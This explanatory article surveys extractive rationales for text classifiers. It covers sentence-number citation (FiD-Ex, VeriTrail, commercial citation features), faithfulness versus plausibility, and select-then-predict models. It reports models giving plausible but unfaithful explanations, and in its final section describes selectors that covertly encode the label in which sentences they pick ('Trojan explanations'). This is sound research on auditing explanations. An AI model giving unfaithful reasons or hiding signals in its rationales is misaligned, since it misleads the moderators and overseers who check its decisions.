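# Explaining classifications by selecting source sentences, and whether this prevents fabricated rationales

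## What counts as a fabricated rationale

A text classifier is a program that reads a text and assigns it a label, such as "spam", "positive review" or "comment to remove". Many classifiers are neural networks, and some are large language models, which generate text and can classify a document on request. People can't read the calculations inside such a network as reasons, so developers often have the model give a reason, called a rationale, along with its label. A moderator handling an appeal or a doctor reviewing a suggested diagnosis can then examine the rationale as well as the label.

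Rationales come in two main forms. An extractive explanation consists only of passages taken unchanged from the input, while a free-text (or abstractive) explanation consists of sentences the model writes in its own words. Free text can express more. As *The Probabilities Also Matter* (Siegel, Heess and colleagues, 2024) points out, it can mention background knowledge that the model used but the input lacks. *WT5?!* (Narang, Roberts and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a city government that denied protesters a permit "because they feared violence". A reader knows that "they" means the government because governments sometimes fear violence from protesters, but no extract can give that reason because the text doesn't state it. An extract is easier to check, however, because the reader only has to judge whether the passage supports the label.

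*Retrieving Versus Understanding Extractive Evidence in Few-Shot Learning* (Elbakian and Carton, 2025) illustrates the difference with a made-up example. Someone posts a comment praising the barbecue at a new restaurant, using a mild swear word for emphasis, and a moderation model wrongly decides to remove it. The free-text explanation is that the comment uses the swear word, "which is a personal attack". A longer, step-by-step version adds that the platform forbids personal attacks, so the comment must be removed. A moderator who sees only one of these explanations has no grounds for objecting. The extractive explanation is the comment's own sentence about great barbecue, and anyone who reads it can see that it attacks nobody.

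Even with the quotation, the model wrongly removes the comment unless a person steps in, but a moderator can see that the quoted sentence is a bad reason for removing it. The example slightly overstates the advantage of extraction, because the comment is only one sentence long and a moderator who had it open would have caught the problem in a free-text rationale too. The advantage should matter more with long documents, which few people reread in full.

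### Three failures under one name

People who worry about "fabricated" rationales have at least three different faults in mind, and a method that cures one may do nothing for the others. Take an invented hotel review of five sentences, which a classifier labels negative:

1. This was my third stay at a Marlow hotel.
2. The station is two streets away.
3. The room was clean.
4. The air conditioning rattled all night and nobody came to fix it.
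5. Breakfast starts at seven.

A rationale contains invented text when it includes a quotation, sentence number or stated fact with no counterpart in the source. For example, a model might justify its label by quoting "The staff were rude at check-in" from a review that contains no such sentence, citing sentence 9 of a five-sentence review, or remarking in free text that the guest found bedbugs when the review does not mention any. A simple program can catch the false quotation by searching the review for it, and the false sentence number by counting the sentences. The bedbug claim is harder to catch because a free-text remark can paraphrase the review, which leaves the program no exact string to search for.

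Now suppose the model cites sentence 2. The search program accepts it because the sentence appears word for word in the review. But a nearby station does not make a review negative, so this is an unsupported reason. A person spots this at once in a hotel review, though the same judgment could require an expert in a report of a clinical trial.

Finally, suppose the model cites sentence 4, which is in the review and is the best available reason for the label. But suppose also that nearly all the Marlow reviews in the classifier's training data were negative, and that the classifier has learned to rely on the hotel's name. It would have answered "negative" even if the air conditioning had been silent. The rationale is then unfaithful because it doesn't reflect what the model relied on, even though it is true and relevant. A reader can't detect this from the review or the explanation without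 experimenting on the model, for instance by removing the hotel's name and checking whether the label changes.

A quoted sentence can also be faithful without supporting the label. If the moderation model did react to the swear word in the barbecue comment, then the quoted sentence is a fairly faithful explanation, even though it doesn't support the label. This is useful to an auditor, because a faithful account of a bad decision shows what needs fixing.

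In sentence selection, the model outputs a sentence number and ordinary software prints that sentence. In principle, this can keep invented text out of what the reader sees, if the software rejects numbers that match no sentence. It cannot by itself remove the other two faults, because the model can still pick sentence 2 instead of sentence 4, or pick sentence 4 for a label it reached through the hotel's name. At most, sentence selection makes an unsupported reason easier to notice.

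Requiring that cited sentences exist in the source is also a weak test, because a model can pass it by citing everything. Siegel and colleagues raise the same problem with an earlier test of free-text explanations, in which researchers insert a word into the input and, if the prediction changes, check whether the explanation mentions the word. A model that repeats the entire input as its explanation always passes. Likewise, a model that cited all five sentences of the hotel review would invent nothing, but it would not explain its classification, because a useful rationale has to leave out what did not matter.

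The literature has not settled on one meaning of "fabricated." *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) injects a hint into a model's reasoning to make it omit something it would usually include, then asks the model why it left that out. The paper counts an answer as a "fabricated explanation" if it gives a concrete but incorrect causal story that contradicts both the hint and the model's usual behavior. Fabrication in this sense is unfaithfulness, and checking quotations against a source would not detect it.

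### Where the worry came from

The concern predates today's chatbots. By 2019 several research groups had built models that attach a written explanation to each prediction, and Camburu, Shillingford and colleagues (2019) asked in *Make Up Your Mind! Adversarial Generation of Inconsistent Natural Language Explanations* whether such a model would contradict itself. In their opening hypothetical example, a model answers two questions about the same image. It says there is an animal "because there is a dog in the image", then says there is no husky because there is no dog.

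Their measurements concern a different task, natural language inference, in which a model decides whether a premise implies a hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither. They took an existing model that writes an explanation for each decision, and trained a second network to take a premise and an explanation and produce a hypothesis likely to elicit that explanation. They then turned each of the first model's explanations into contradictory statements by deleting a "not" or switching the sentence pattern, for example changing "One cannot eat and sleep simultaneously" to "Eat implies sleep". The second network proposed a hypothesis for each contradictory statement, and the researchers checked whether the first model, given that hypothesis, produced one of the contradictory statements word for word.

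The model sometimes gave contradictory explanations. Given that a man in a red jacket is snowboarding, it accepted the statement that he is outside in the snow because "Snowboarding is done outside." But it classified the statement that he is outside as a contradiction because "Snowboarding is not done outside." The procedure found 540 distinct pairs of inconsistent explanations from 9,824 test items. The researchers inspected 100 pairs by hand and judged 82% of the generated hypotheses realistic. They therefore estimated about 443 genuine cases, a success rate of roughly 4.5%. Three attempts to find inconsistencies by manual search failed.

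The result suggests that the rationales may be unfaithful but does not prove it. Camburu and colleagues note that a contradiction means either that at least one explanation misdescribes the decision or that at least one decision was faulty, and their method cannot distinguish between the two. In the model they tested, a separate network computed the label from the explanation alone, so faulty decisions are a realistic possibility. The model may have made a mistake about snowboarding and described that mistake accurately in its explanation.

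The following year, Narang and colleagues at Google made written rationales much easier to produce. They started from T5, a pre-trained model that treats every task as turning one text into another, and trained it to respond to "explain sentiment:" and a film review with an output such as "negative explanation: the acting was terrible". Their system, WT5 (for "Why, T5?"), needed no special architecture, only training examples in this format. Siegel and colleagues observe that a prediction can depend on a written explanation only if the explanation comes first. WT5 wrote its label first, so the explanation could draw on the label but could not influence it.

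Narang and colleagues had five raters judge whether the explanation supported the predicted label in each of 100 examples per dataset. A majority of raters approved 94% of the larger model's explanations for film reviews. For natural language inference, they approved 90% of the model's explanations, compared with 78% of those people had written for the same dataset. For reading comprehension, they approved 50% of the model's explanations and 51% of the passages people had marked.

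WT5 could also give extractive explanations, but it had to generate each passage token by token, so it could produce a passage that the input did not contain. The developers matched each output against the source and ignored those without a match. They say such mismatches "rarely happened in practice" but give no count. Their larger worry, which they concede in the conclusion, was that the model "could potentially just make up a reasonable-sounding explanation" instead of accurately describing how it decided. This worry about unfaithful rationales applies as much to a perfectly copied passage as to free text.

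### Faithfulness and plausibility

The vocabulary for these distinctions comes largely from *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020), an opinion paper on evaluating explanations in natural language processing. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness is how accurately it reflects the reasoning process behind the model's prediction. Their follow-up, *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020), adds that an explanation can be plausible regardless of whether the model was correct or the explanation is faithful. Researchers usually measure the plausibility of extracts by how well they agree with the passages people would choose.

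Jacovi and Goldberg illustrate the danger of confusing convincing explanations with faithful ones through the example of a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that the judge takes for the model's reasoning. An explanation that is convincing but unfaithful may be the worst case, because it leads the judge to trust the prediction more than is warranted. An obviously poor explanation would at least make the judge hesitate.

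Some common ways of grading explanations don't measure faithfulness. People who rate explanations can only judge how plausible they are, because they can't see how the model reached its decision. If they could, they wouldn't need an explanation. Comparison with human-marked evidence has the same limit. The marks show what the model should have used, but it may have used something else, especially when its label is wrong. WT5's 94% is therefore a good plausibility score, but it doesn't show whether the explanations are faithful.

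A rationale can be fabricated even if it helps users make better decisions. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when its answer is wrong. Users soon learn to trust the answers with highlighted content words and make better decisions, although every highlight misstates what the model used.

They also object to treating faithfulness as a yes-or-no property. An explanation is a simplification, so it loses information, and a critic can always find an input for which it departs from what the model did. They argue that it is better to ask how faithful a method is for a given model and task, or for a given kind of input, and whether that is enough for the purpose. A method still needs testing even if its designers call it inherently interpretable.

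Both ideas are still in use. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) adopts the definitions and the graded view. *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation* (2026) concludes that a plausible rationale shows that a model can generate rationales, not that it has explained its decision. It also notes that people can give convincing reasons even for choices whose outcomes an experimenter has secretly altered.

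By this standard, Elbakian and Carton regard every explanation that a model gives on request, extractive or free-text, as intrinsically unfaithful, because the model only produces it alongside the label. That seems too strong if faithfulness comes in degrees. Such an explanation is not guaranteed to match the model's reasoning, but experiments can still test how closely it does. Elbakian and Carton are more persuasive when they argue that the useful question for someone checking decisions is whether a wrong explanation signals a wrong label. An extract could pass that test, which they call external faithfulness, without revealing anything about how the model works internally.

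### The claim made for sentence markers

*FiD-Ex* (Lakhotia, Paranjape and colleagues, 2020) describes a sentence-selection system built at Facebook AI and the University of Washington on T5, the model that also underlies WT5. The system places a marker before each input sentence and outputs markers in place of the sentences. The abstract gives its purpose as "to eliminate explanation fabrication by encouraging extractive generation". Elsewhere, the paper makes the milder claims that the markers "alleviate" the problem or reduce the model's ability to fabricate. The conference version of *FiD-Ex* (Lakhotia, Paranjape and colleagues, 2021) keeps "eliminate" in its abstract.

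Lakhotia and colleagues use "fabrication" for both new facts that a model draws from its stored knowledge and reasonable-sounding justifications for incorrect predictions. For the second, they cite Camburu and colleagues' example of the denied dog as a finding, but it was only an illustration, and the experiment measured inconsistency. Markers do not prevent this second kind of fabrication. When asked whether Indiana has mountains, FiD-Ex wrongly answered yes and cited three real sentences about fields, gently rolling hills and ravines. The sentences were not invented, but they do not support the answer. As in the barbecue case, a reader can at least see the mistake.

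Lakhotia and colleagues make no claim about the system's faithfulness. They write in the 2021 version that they aim to give users evidence for predictions, and that measures of causal faithfulness therefore "do not apply".

The case for markers is strongest for the remaining type of fabrication, invented text, because any valid marker leads back to an unaltered sentence. But a model can still generate markers for sentences that don't exist. In an example from the appendix to the 2020 version, FiD-Ex wrongly answered that Taco Bell has no restaurants on the east coast, and cited sentences 261 to 265, which its input did not contain. It answered correctly when asked whether Costa Rica belongs to the Ring of Fire, but cited ten sentences that were also missing from its input.

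## How a model is made to answer with sentence numbers

In sentence selection, an ordinary program splits the text into sentences, puts a number before each one and keeps a table of which number belongs to which sentence. The language model receives the numbered text with a question or a list of possible labels, and outputs a label and one or more numbers. The program then looks up each number in its table, rejects any it can't find, and prints the stored sentences beside the label.

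For the hotel review described earlier, the model might output "negative, 4", and the program would print the sentence about the air conditioning. The model can't misquote the sentence because it doesn't reproduce it.

### The format in FiD-Ex

Lakhotia and colleagues illustrate their format with the question of whether Sanskrit is the first language of the world. It comes from BoolQ, a dataset of yes-or-no questions about long Wikipedia passages. One sentence of the passage places Sanskrit in the Indo-European family, and the next adds that "it" is one of three ancient documented languages that probably arose from a common root. Sanskrit was not the first language if it had an ancestor, so the answer is "False".

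FiD-Ex receives an input that begins "explain boolq question: Is Sanskrit the first language of the world passage: S1", followed by the first sentence, then S2 and the second sentence, and so on. Its output is "False explanation: S2 explanation: S3", and a program replaces the two markers with the sentences they stand for. WT5 would have to write out both sentences after its answer. FiD-Ex learns its format from training examples in which people have marked the supporting sentences.

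As in WT5, the model outputs the label first. The markers are ordinary text, which the model handles in smaller pieces. Lakhotia and colleagues describe no restriction on how the model combines these pieces, so it could produce "S261" for a passage with far fewer sentences.

FiD-Ex splits long passages into chunks and puts the question in front of each. The average BoolQ passage has 3,391 tokens (words or parts of words) in 165 sentences, whereas earlier systems typically cut their input off at 512 or 1,024 tokens. For BoolQ, FiD-Ex uses up to ten chunks of 512 tokens. The encoder, the part of the network that turns text into numerical representations, processes each chunk separately. The decoder, which writes the output, can then draw on all the chunks at once. Encoding the chunks separately saves computation because this type of encoder compares every token with every other token in its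 input. Ten chunks of 512 tokens require about 2.6 million comparisons, while a single text of 5,120 tokens requires about 26 million.

The program numbers the sentences before it divides the passage into chunks. If the numbering restarted in each chunk, a passage could contain ten sentences called S1, and a citation of S1 would be ambiguous. In one printed example, about whether the Tour de France takes the same route every year, the first chunk ends with S15, and the next repeats the question and continues from S16. FiD-Ex cited S8 to S17, which includes sentences from both chunks.

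### Prompts, constraints and quotations

A developer can get the same kind of output from a general-purpose language model without training it, by describing the format in the prompt. *VeriTrail* (Metropolitansky and Larson, 2025) describes a Microsoft Research system that does this to check whether source documents support the claims in a text written by a language model. The system splits the sources into sentences and gives each a unique ID. It then prompts the model for the IDs of all sentences that strongly imply that a claim, or any part of it, is true or false. The model may give ranges such as 5-10, and it separately lists any sentences that a reader needs as context.

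The prompt also warns the model that it will be "heavily penalized" for citing the wrong ID. The warning may make the model more careful, but it cannot stop the model from citing a wrong ID. After the model responds, the program discards any ID it did not assign and maps the rest to their sentences. Metropolitansky and Larson conclude that this "guarantees that the sentences included in the evidence trail are not hallucinated."

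Discarding invalid IDs can lead to a wrong verdict. VeriTrail gives a claim the verdict "Not Fully Supported" when no sentences are selected for it. If a model found the right evidence but garbled every ID, the procedure as described would treat the garbled IDs as a lack of evidence. A safer program would ask the model again when the list is empty, before giving a verdict.

*User-Centric Evidence Ranking for Attribution and Fact Verification* (2026) prompts the model for one sentence number at a time. After the first choice, the model receives the sentences already selected and must name exactly one more that, combined with them, relates directly to the statement. This lets the model gather evidence spread across several sentences, but the instructions don't let it answer that nothing else is relevant.

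Constrained decoding prevents invalid numbers while the model is writing. A language model produces one token at a time, and at each step assigns a probability p(t) to every possible next token t. Let A be the set of tokens that can still lead to a valid output. The software replaces p(t) with

p′(t) = p(t) / Σ p(u), summed over all u in A, if t is in A, and p′(t) = 0 otherwise.

Suppose the last sentence is S137 and the model writes its numbers digit by digit. After "S13", the software allows either another digit from 0 to 7 or the end of the number. After "S26", it allows only the end of the number, so the model cannot write S261. This method is called constrained decoding, and Metropolitansky and Larson mention it as an exception to the general rule that a language model may alter its source text.

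The constraint hides errors without preventing them. A model that was about to write S261 would have to stop at S26, a real sentence cited only because its number starts with the same digits. If the program instead let the model write S261 and then discarded it as invalid, the operator would see that something had gone wrong. A constrained format should also allow an empty list, or the model will have to cite a sentence even when none supports the label.

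A developer can avoid having the model generate sentence numbers by running a yes-or-no classifier on each sentence. The classifier predicts whether the sentence supports the label, and the program keeps those that receive a "yes". Invalid numbers can't arise because the program tracks which sentence is being classified.

The weakness of this approach is that evidence often spans several sentences. Metropolitansky and Larson give the example of a claim that a company acquired two startups in 2020 as part of its expansion into healthcare. If one passage mentions the first acquisition, another the second, and a third the healthcare strategy, no single passage supports the claim, and a classifier that sees one at a time may reject all three.

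INFUSE, an earlier method that Metropolitansky and Larson used for comparison, partly addresses this. It scores each sentence on whether the sentence implies the claim or the claim implies the sentence. It then adds the best-scoring sentences to a set until the set starts to seem less relevant to the claim, and judges the claim against the whole set. In their tests, it recognized only 37% of the supported claims about books and 0.3% of those about a collection of 1,479 news articles. These figures come from the developers of a rival method. They also measure the final verdicts, so they don't show how much of the failure came from the choice of sentences.

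The remaining option is to have the model quote the text and then search the source for the quotation. *Can LLMs extract human-like fine-grained evidence for evidence-based fact-checking?* (2025) prompts the model for the shortest passages that support a claim and requires each to be "character-for-character identical" to the source, including any grammatical errors. Like VeriTrail's warning, this instruction does not guarantee that the model will comply, so a program still has to check the result.

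*Understanding before verifying* (2026) describes a system that checks citations in scientific papers and allows for the model sometimes paraphrasing or shortening a sentence. The system first looks for a source sentence identical to the output after normalizing both. If that fails, it accepts a source sentence that contains the output or is contained in it, and takes the longest match. This second rule recovers shortened quotations but can also accept distorted ones. Suppose a model quoted the hotel review as "The room was clean but the bathroom was filthy". If normalization removes the full stop, the system would match this to "The room was clean". A reader shown the match would see real text, but the model's reason for the label would have been the part it made up.

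The variants differ in how much the model must write and in what happens when it makes a mistake. The lengths below are for citing two sentences from an average BoolQ passage, where a sentence has about 21 tokens.

| Variant | What the model writes | Result of a mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Trained markers, no check | Two short markers | A number with no sentence, or the wrong sentence |
| Prompted IDs, with a check | Two short IDs | A missing citation, or the wrong sentence |
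| Constrained decoding | Two short IDs | The wrong sentence |
| Yes-or-no classifier | 165 one-word answers | A sentence wrongly kept or left out |
| Quotation, with string matching | About 41 tokens | A failed match, or a match to the wrong sentence |

Sentence numbers are shorter than quotations, but mistakes in them are harder to detect. If a model writes 5 when it means 4, the program prints a different sentence from the source without detecting an error. A wrong letter in a quotation usually makes an exact match fail, which exposes the mistake. Exact matching may also reject a quotation because the model harmlessly corrected a typing error in the source, but a false alarm is easier to deal with than an undetected error. Asking for both the number and the first few words of the sentence would catch many mistakes while adding little to the output. VeriTrail's prompt already has the model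 write a quotation beside each ID before its final answer, although the published procedure checks only the ID.

### What commercial services return

Some language model providers have built citation into their services, mainly for answering questions about documents, but they differ in how precisely their citations identify the source text. *Citations*, Anthropic's documentation for a feature of its Claude models, describes a system close to sentence selection. The service splits plain text and PDFs into sentences, the model outputs citations in a standard format, and software converts these into the cited text and its location. Developers pay for the citation the model outputs but not for the quoted text, which does not count as output.

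For plain text, the location is a range of characters. In Anthropic's example, the document reads "The grass is green. The sky is blue." and the citation for the color of the grass covers characters 0 to 20. According to a separate Anthropic guide, Claude can cite several sentences together but nothing shorter than a sentence. For PDFs, the location is only a range of pages, although the citation also includes the cited text. Developers can also divide a document into blocks and receive block numbers, which work as sentence numbers if each block contains one sentence.

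Anthropic said in an earlier version of the page that citations were "guaranteed to contain valid pointers" to the documents. The current version describes the same conversion but omits that guarantee. It also warns that the service doesn't guarantee a citation for every value a developer asks it to extract, and that asking for output only in JSON, a common format for structured data, may produce few or no citations. This matters for classification because developers often want the label in a structured format.

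Google's *File search* documents a Gemini tool that uses coarser pointers. The tool divides files into chunks, retrieves those that seem relevant to a question and passes them to the model. Its citations refer to these chunks and sometimes to page numbers. Google says they show "which parts of your uploaded documents were used to generate the answer", but a citation can't establish this, because the model may cite a chunk it received but answer from something else.

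A citation from OpenAI's file search tool contains a file ID, a filename and a number called "index". In *How to handle file citations with the new Responses API?*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, an engineer who worked on the feature confirms that this number marks where the citation belongs in the answer, not a place in the source. The reader therefore knows which file to open but has to search it for the passage.

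Most research also uses coarse pointers. *Attribution, Citation, and Quotation* (Schreieder, Schopf and Färber, 2025) surveyed 134 papers on generating text with evidence and found that 43% cited whole documents and 40% cited paragraphs. Only 12% cited sentences, although such fine-grained citation was growing faster. Precise citation also seems to be harder for models. In *Explicit Evidence Grounding via Structured Inline Citation Generation* (2026), models were much less successful at locating the exact passage than at choosing the right document.

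### What a valid number guarantees

Let s₁, …, s_N be the sentences that the model received, in order, and let R be the set of numbers it outputs. For each number i in R, the program displays the stored sentence sᵢ. The guarantee is then:

If R ⊆ {1, …, N}, then {sᵢ : i ∈ R} ⊆ {s₁, …, s_N}.

If every number is valid, every displayed sentence exists in the source, because the program can only display what it stored under a valid number. This guarantee holds however the numbers are chosen, even if a program picks one at random from 1 to 5 for the hotel review.

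The guarantee doesn't involve the label, so it can't show that the cited sentences support the label. For example, FiD-Ex wrongly answered yes when asked whether a company can have a social security number, and cited S28 to S31. All four sentences exist in the passage, so a range check would accept them. S28 is a section heading, and S29 and S30 explain that some religious objectors could opt out of Social Security, so not everyone has a number. S31 says that corporations must obtain these numbers from their employees. The model may have chosen S31 because it mentions both corporations and social security numbers, but the numbers belong to the employees.

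The guarantee also doesn't show that the model relied on the sentences. A classifier that reacts only to the hotel's name can output the same "negative, 4" as one that relies on what the review says about the air conditioning, so checking the output alone can't distinguish them.

The guarantee also covers only the text that the program looks up. VeriTrail's model returns a written summary along with its sentence IDs, and checking the IDs doesn't keep invented text out of the summary.

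### Gaps in practice

Even the limited guarantee holds only if N is the number of sentences in the model's input, which may be smaller than the number in the document. FiD-Ex cited S261 to S265 for Taco Bell, and again when asked whether the Harry Potter films had won any Oscars. The Harry Potter passage it received, as printed, stops at S126. The full article ran to at least S300, since people marked evidence in S297 to S300, but that part had been cut from the input. A program that checked the numbers against the full article would have accepted S261 to S265 and shown readers five real sentences that were never in the model's input. The list for Costa Rica also started at S261, so the model may have learned a pattern in training that had little to do with the passage it was given.

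Counting errors can pass even a correct range check. Lakhotia and colleagues number sentences from S1 when they describe their method but from S0 in their printed examples. Programmers often mix the two conventions because many programming languages count list items from zero. If the model sees the hotel review numbered from 1 but the program counts from 0, the output 4 retrieves the fifth sentence, "Breakfast starts at seven", instead of the fourth. If the program instead subtracts 1 from each number, an output of 0 becomes −1, which in Python means the last item in the list, so the program prints the last sentence without reporting an error.

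Anthropic's citation feature counts documents, characters and blocks from 0 but pages from 1, and each range excludes its end number. A citation with start page 5 and end page 6 therefore refers only to page 5.

Sentence splitting causes a different problem, because the guarantee applies to whatever the program treats as a sentence. In the FiD-Ex examples, the title "Taco Bell" is split between S0 and S1. The exclamation mark in the company name Yum! Brands apparently also counted as the end of a sentence, so S52 reads only "Brands on May 16, 2002." In an article about groundhogs, a break after the abbreviation "cf." leaves a sentence containing only the name of the Lenape language and one Lenape word. A program could display any of these fragments without inventing a word, but a reader would learn almost nothing from them. The segmentation came with the benchmark data, so training FiD-Ex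 better would not have fixed it. Automatic splitting is least reliable for lists and transcripts, but developers can divide these themselves with a feature such as Anthropic's custom blocks.

Correctly split sentences can also be unclear on their own. If FiD-Ex had cited only S3 for the Sanskrit question, the reader would not have known what the "It" at the start of the sentence referred to. Metropolitansky and Larson give the example "He served as its CEO from 2006-2010", which can't confirm that John Smith ran Company X unless the reader knows what "He" and "its" refer to.

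The model that gives the verdict receives context along with the selected sentences. If a sentence comes from an original document, the verdict model receives the full passage around it. If it comes from an intermediate summary written by a language model, the verdict model receives that summary. This context resolves the pronouns in the selected sentences, but the verdict can then depend on text outside the cited sentences.

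## Models that classify from the selected sentences alone

FiD-Ex reads the whole passage before it outputs a label, so the label can depend on sentences the model doesn't cite. Select-then-predict models prevent this by using a selector, which reads the whole text and picks some passages, and a classifier, which assigns the label from those passages alone. If the selector picks only sentence 4 of the hotel review, the classifier doesn't receive the hotel's name and can't use it to assign the label.

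Unlike sentence markers, this design guarantees that the classifier can't rely directly on the unselected text. The classifier still draws on what it learned in training, and in question answering it also sees the question. For the guarantee to hold, the software must remove the unselected text before the classifier processes anything. Jain, Pinter and colleagues (2020) point out in *Learning to Faithfully Rationalize by Construction* that modern networks represent each word by numbers that can also encode the words around it. If a classifier received such numbers for sentence 4, computed from the full review, it might still pick up the hotel's name.

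### Learning what to select

Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola (2016), in *Rationalizing Neural Predictions*, trained a selector and a classifier together on beer reviews. Each review came with ratings for qualities such as look and smell, but the training data didn't show which words justified a rating. The selector therefore had to learn this from the ratings alone, under pressure to keep its selections short and connected. For one review, the cost of a selection is

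cost(z, x, y) = ‖enc(z, x) − y‖² + λ₁‖z‖ + λ₂ Σₜ |zₜ − zₜ₋₁|

Here x is the review, a sequence of words, and y holds the reviewer's ratings, scaled between 0 and 1. The selection z has one entry per word, with zₜ = 1 if the selector keeps word t and 0 if not. The classifier, which Lei and colleagues call the encoder, predicts the ratings enc(z, x) from the kept words. The first term is the squared error of this prediction, the second counts the kept words, and the third counts the switches between keeping and dropping. The weights λ₁ and λ₂ set how much brevity and continuity matter relative to accuracy.

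The five-sentence hotel review illustrates the penalties, counting sentences instead of words. Keeping only sentence 4 gives one kept sentence and two switches. Adding sentence 3 gives two kept sentences but still two switches, because the sentences are adjacent. Adding sentence 2 instead gives two kept sentences and four switches.

The selector assigns probabilities to possible selections, and training minimizes the expected loss over all the reviews. There are too many selections to try them all, so Lei and colleagues draw a few at random, compute the loss for each, and adjust the selector to make those with lower losses more likely. Results can vary widely between training runs. When Jain and colleagues repeated a version of the method on short film-review sentences with different random seeds, its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, ranged from 0.49 to 0.83.

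Paranjape, Joshi and colleagues (2020), in *An Information Bottleneck Approach for Controlling Conciseness in Rationale Extraction*, select whole sentences. An information bottleneck is a compressed version of the input that keeps as little information about the input as possible while still predicting the output well. In their system, the compressed version is the set of selected sentences, and training minimizes

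L = E[−log q_φ(y | m ⊙ x)] + β Σⱼ KL(p_θ(mⱼ | x) ‖ r(mⱼ))

The text x now consists of sentences x₁ to xₙ, and y is the correct label. The mask m has an entry mⱼ for each sentence, 1 to keep it and 0 to drop it, and m ⊙ x is the text with the dropped sentences blanked out. The selector, with parameters θ, keeps each sentence with probability p_θ(mⱼ = 1 | x). The classifier, with parameters φ, gives the correct label probability q_φ(y | m ⊙ x). E is the average over masks drawn from the selector, and the first term is large when the classifier does badly on the selected sentences.

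The second term controls length. The developer chooses a number π, the share of sentences that a rationale should contain, and r is a fixed distribution that keeps every sentence with probability π. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the selector departs from r. If the selector keeps a sentence with probability p, the divergence is

p ln(p/π) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − π))

and β sets its weight against the classification error. With π = 0.2, keeping a sentence for certain costs ln 5, or about 1.61, while dropping one for certain costs about 0.22. For the hotel review, keeping one sentence and dropping four therefore costs about 2.50, and keeping all five costs about 8.05. After training, the system simply keeps the highest-scoring share π of the sentences.

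### What the restriction costs

Jain and colleagues made training simpler with a method called FRESH. They first train an ordinary classifier on full texts and use its attention weights or gradients to score how important each word seems. They keep the highest-scoring words, either scattered or as one continuous passage, and train a new classifier only on these extracts. The scores need not describe the first classifier faithfully, because the system discards that classifier's label. The user gets the new classifier's label and the extract, which is the only text from the document that the new classifier saw.

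*Make Your Decision Convincing! A Unified Two-Stage Framework* (Du, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) combines this separation with sentence markers. Its system, SADM (Self-Attribution and Decision-Making), prompts a single T5 model twice. The model first extracts the rationale as sentence numbers. It then receives the question or claim with the selected sentences and makes a decision. The decision stage is trained mainly on evidence marked by people, along with some examples that include the whole passage.

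The table below compares each system, which classifies from the selection alone, with a version that uses the whole text. The whole-text score comes first in each pair. The task in FEVER is to decide whether a passage supports a claim, in MultiRC whether an answer to a question is true, and in Evidence Inference what effect a treatment had in a medical trial.

| Task | Paranjape and colleagues (F1) | FRESH (F1) | SADM (accuracy) |
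|---|---|---|---|
| FEVER | 89.5 → 84.7 | not tested | 93.3 → 93.1 |
| MultiRC | 66.8 → 62.1 | 68 → 67 | 80.9 → 80.1 |
| BoolQ | 65.6 → 65.2 | not tested | 75.2 → 74.3 |
| Film reviews | 91.0 → 84.0 | 95 → 94 | 95.9 → 94.9 |
| Evidence Inference | 52.1 → 46.3 | 73 → 68 | 66.9 → 68.3 |

The columns aren't comparable because the systems use different models and prepare the texts differently. SADM also learned from human-marked evidence, unlike the other two, and the FRESH figures are for the best of its four variants on each task. But within each column, the loss is usually modest, and SADM gained slightly on Evidence Inference. FRESH lost the most on single sentences from film reviews, falling from 90 to 81. It kept 20% of the words there, or only three or four in an average sentence of 17.

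Much of the loss seems to come from choosing the wrong sentences. When Paranjape and colleagues trained and tested a classifier on human-marked evidence alone, it scored 85.9 on BoolQ, compared with 65.6 for the full-text model. Part of that gain may come from the annotators' own work, because deciding which sentences settle a question is close to answering it.

These experiments used BERT and T5 models that are small by current standards, so the exact losses are mainly of historical interest. A more serious objection is that the selector still processes the entire source text.

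### How a selection can give away the label

Suppose a selector reads each hotel review in full and decides whether it is positive. It then sends the classifier sentence 1 of every positive review and sentence 2 of every negative one, whatever those sentences say. From the Marlow review, the classifier receives "S2: The station is two streets away." From a positive review, it might receive "S1: We arrived on a Tuesday."

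The classifier only has to learn that S1 means positive and S2 means negative. If the selector judges 90% of reviews correctly, the pair will label 90% correctly without the classifier needing to read an opinion. If someone rewrote the second sentence of the Marlow review as "The view was wonderful", the pair could still answer "negative" and show the reader that sentence as its rationale. The sentence would be real and the only part of the review that the classifier received, but the decision would rest on text that the reader doesn't see.

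Neither training objective rules this out. The information-bottleneck penalty is the same for keeping sentence 1 or 2 as for keeping sentence 4. Lei and colleagues' penalties are no higher for sentence 1 or 2 than for sentence 4. Both objectives reward correct labels and short selections, but neither has a term for whether the selected words make sense as a reason.

Removing the sentence numbers before the second stage would defeat this code but leave many others available. *The Irrationality of Neural Rationale Models* (Zheng, Booth and colleagues, 2021) describes a selector that keeps the first word of a positive text and the first two words of a negative one. Limiting the length of the rationale doesn't help much either, because encoding a yes-or-no label takes only two distinguishable selections, and there are 13,530 ways to choose two sentences from an average BoolQ passage of 165 sentences.

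Yu, Chang and colleagues (2019), in *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization*, call this failure degeneration. In their toy example, the selector keeps the first word for one label and the last word for the other. To look for degeneration in practice, they trained Lei and colleagues' model to judge the appearance of beers. The model tended to select color words. From a positive review that praised a "huge tan head" and "thick lacing", it kept only "dark-brown/black color". Yu and colleagues suspect that the selector had split the color words into a positive and a negative set. That is plausible, but reviewers may simply like the look of dark beers.

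In another experiment, which gives stronger evidence, they built a selector that first predicts the label from the full review and then uses its prediction to choose about eight words. The classifier reached 87.0% accuracy from those words, compared with 87.1% from full reviews. A separate model, trained on the words left behind, reached 85.8%. When the words were selected at random instead, the leftovers gave only 83.1%. The selector's chosen words therefore contained nearly everything the classifier needed to get the label right, while the evidence for the label remained in the discarded text. This is what one would expect if the selected words mainly acted as a code for the label.

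In *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, Jacovi and Goldberg call such rationales Trojan explanations, because they carry information in ways a reader wouldn't expect. They tested for these by training another model to predict a system's decisions from which word positions were kept, without the words themselves. For Lei and colleagues' method on film reviews, the positions alone predicted 69% of the decisions, against 50% for random guessing. Counts of punctuation marks and capital letters in the selected text also predicted decisions better than the same counts in the full text.

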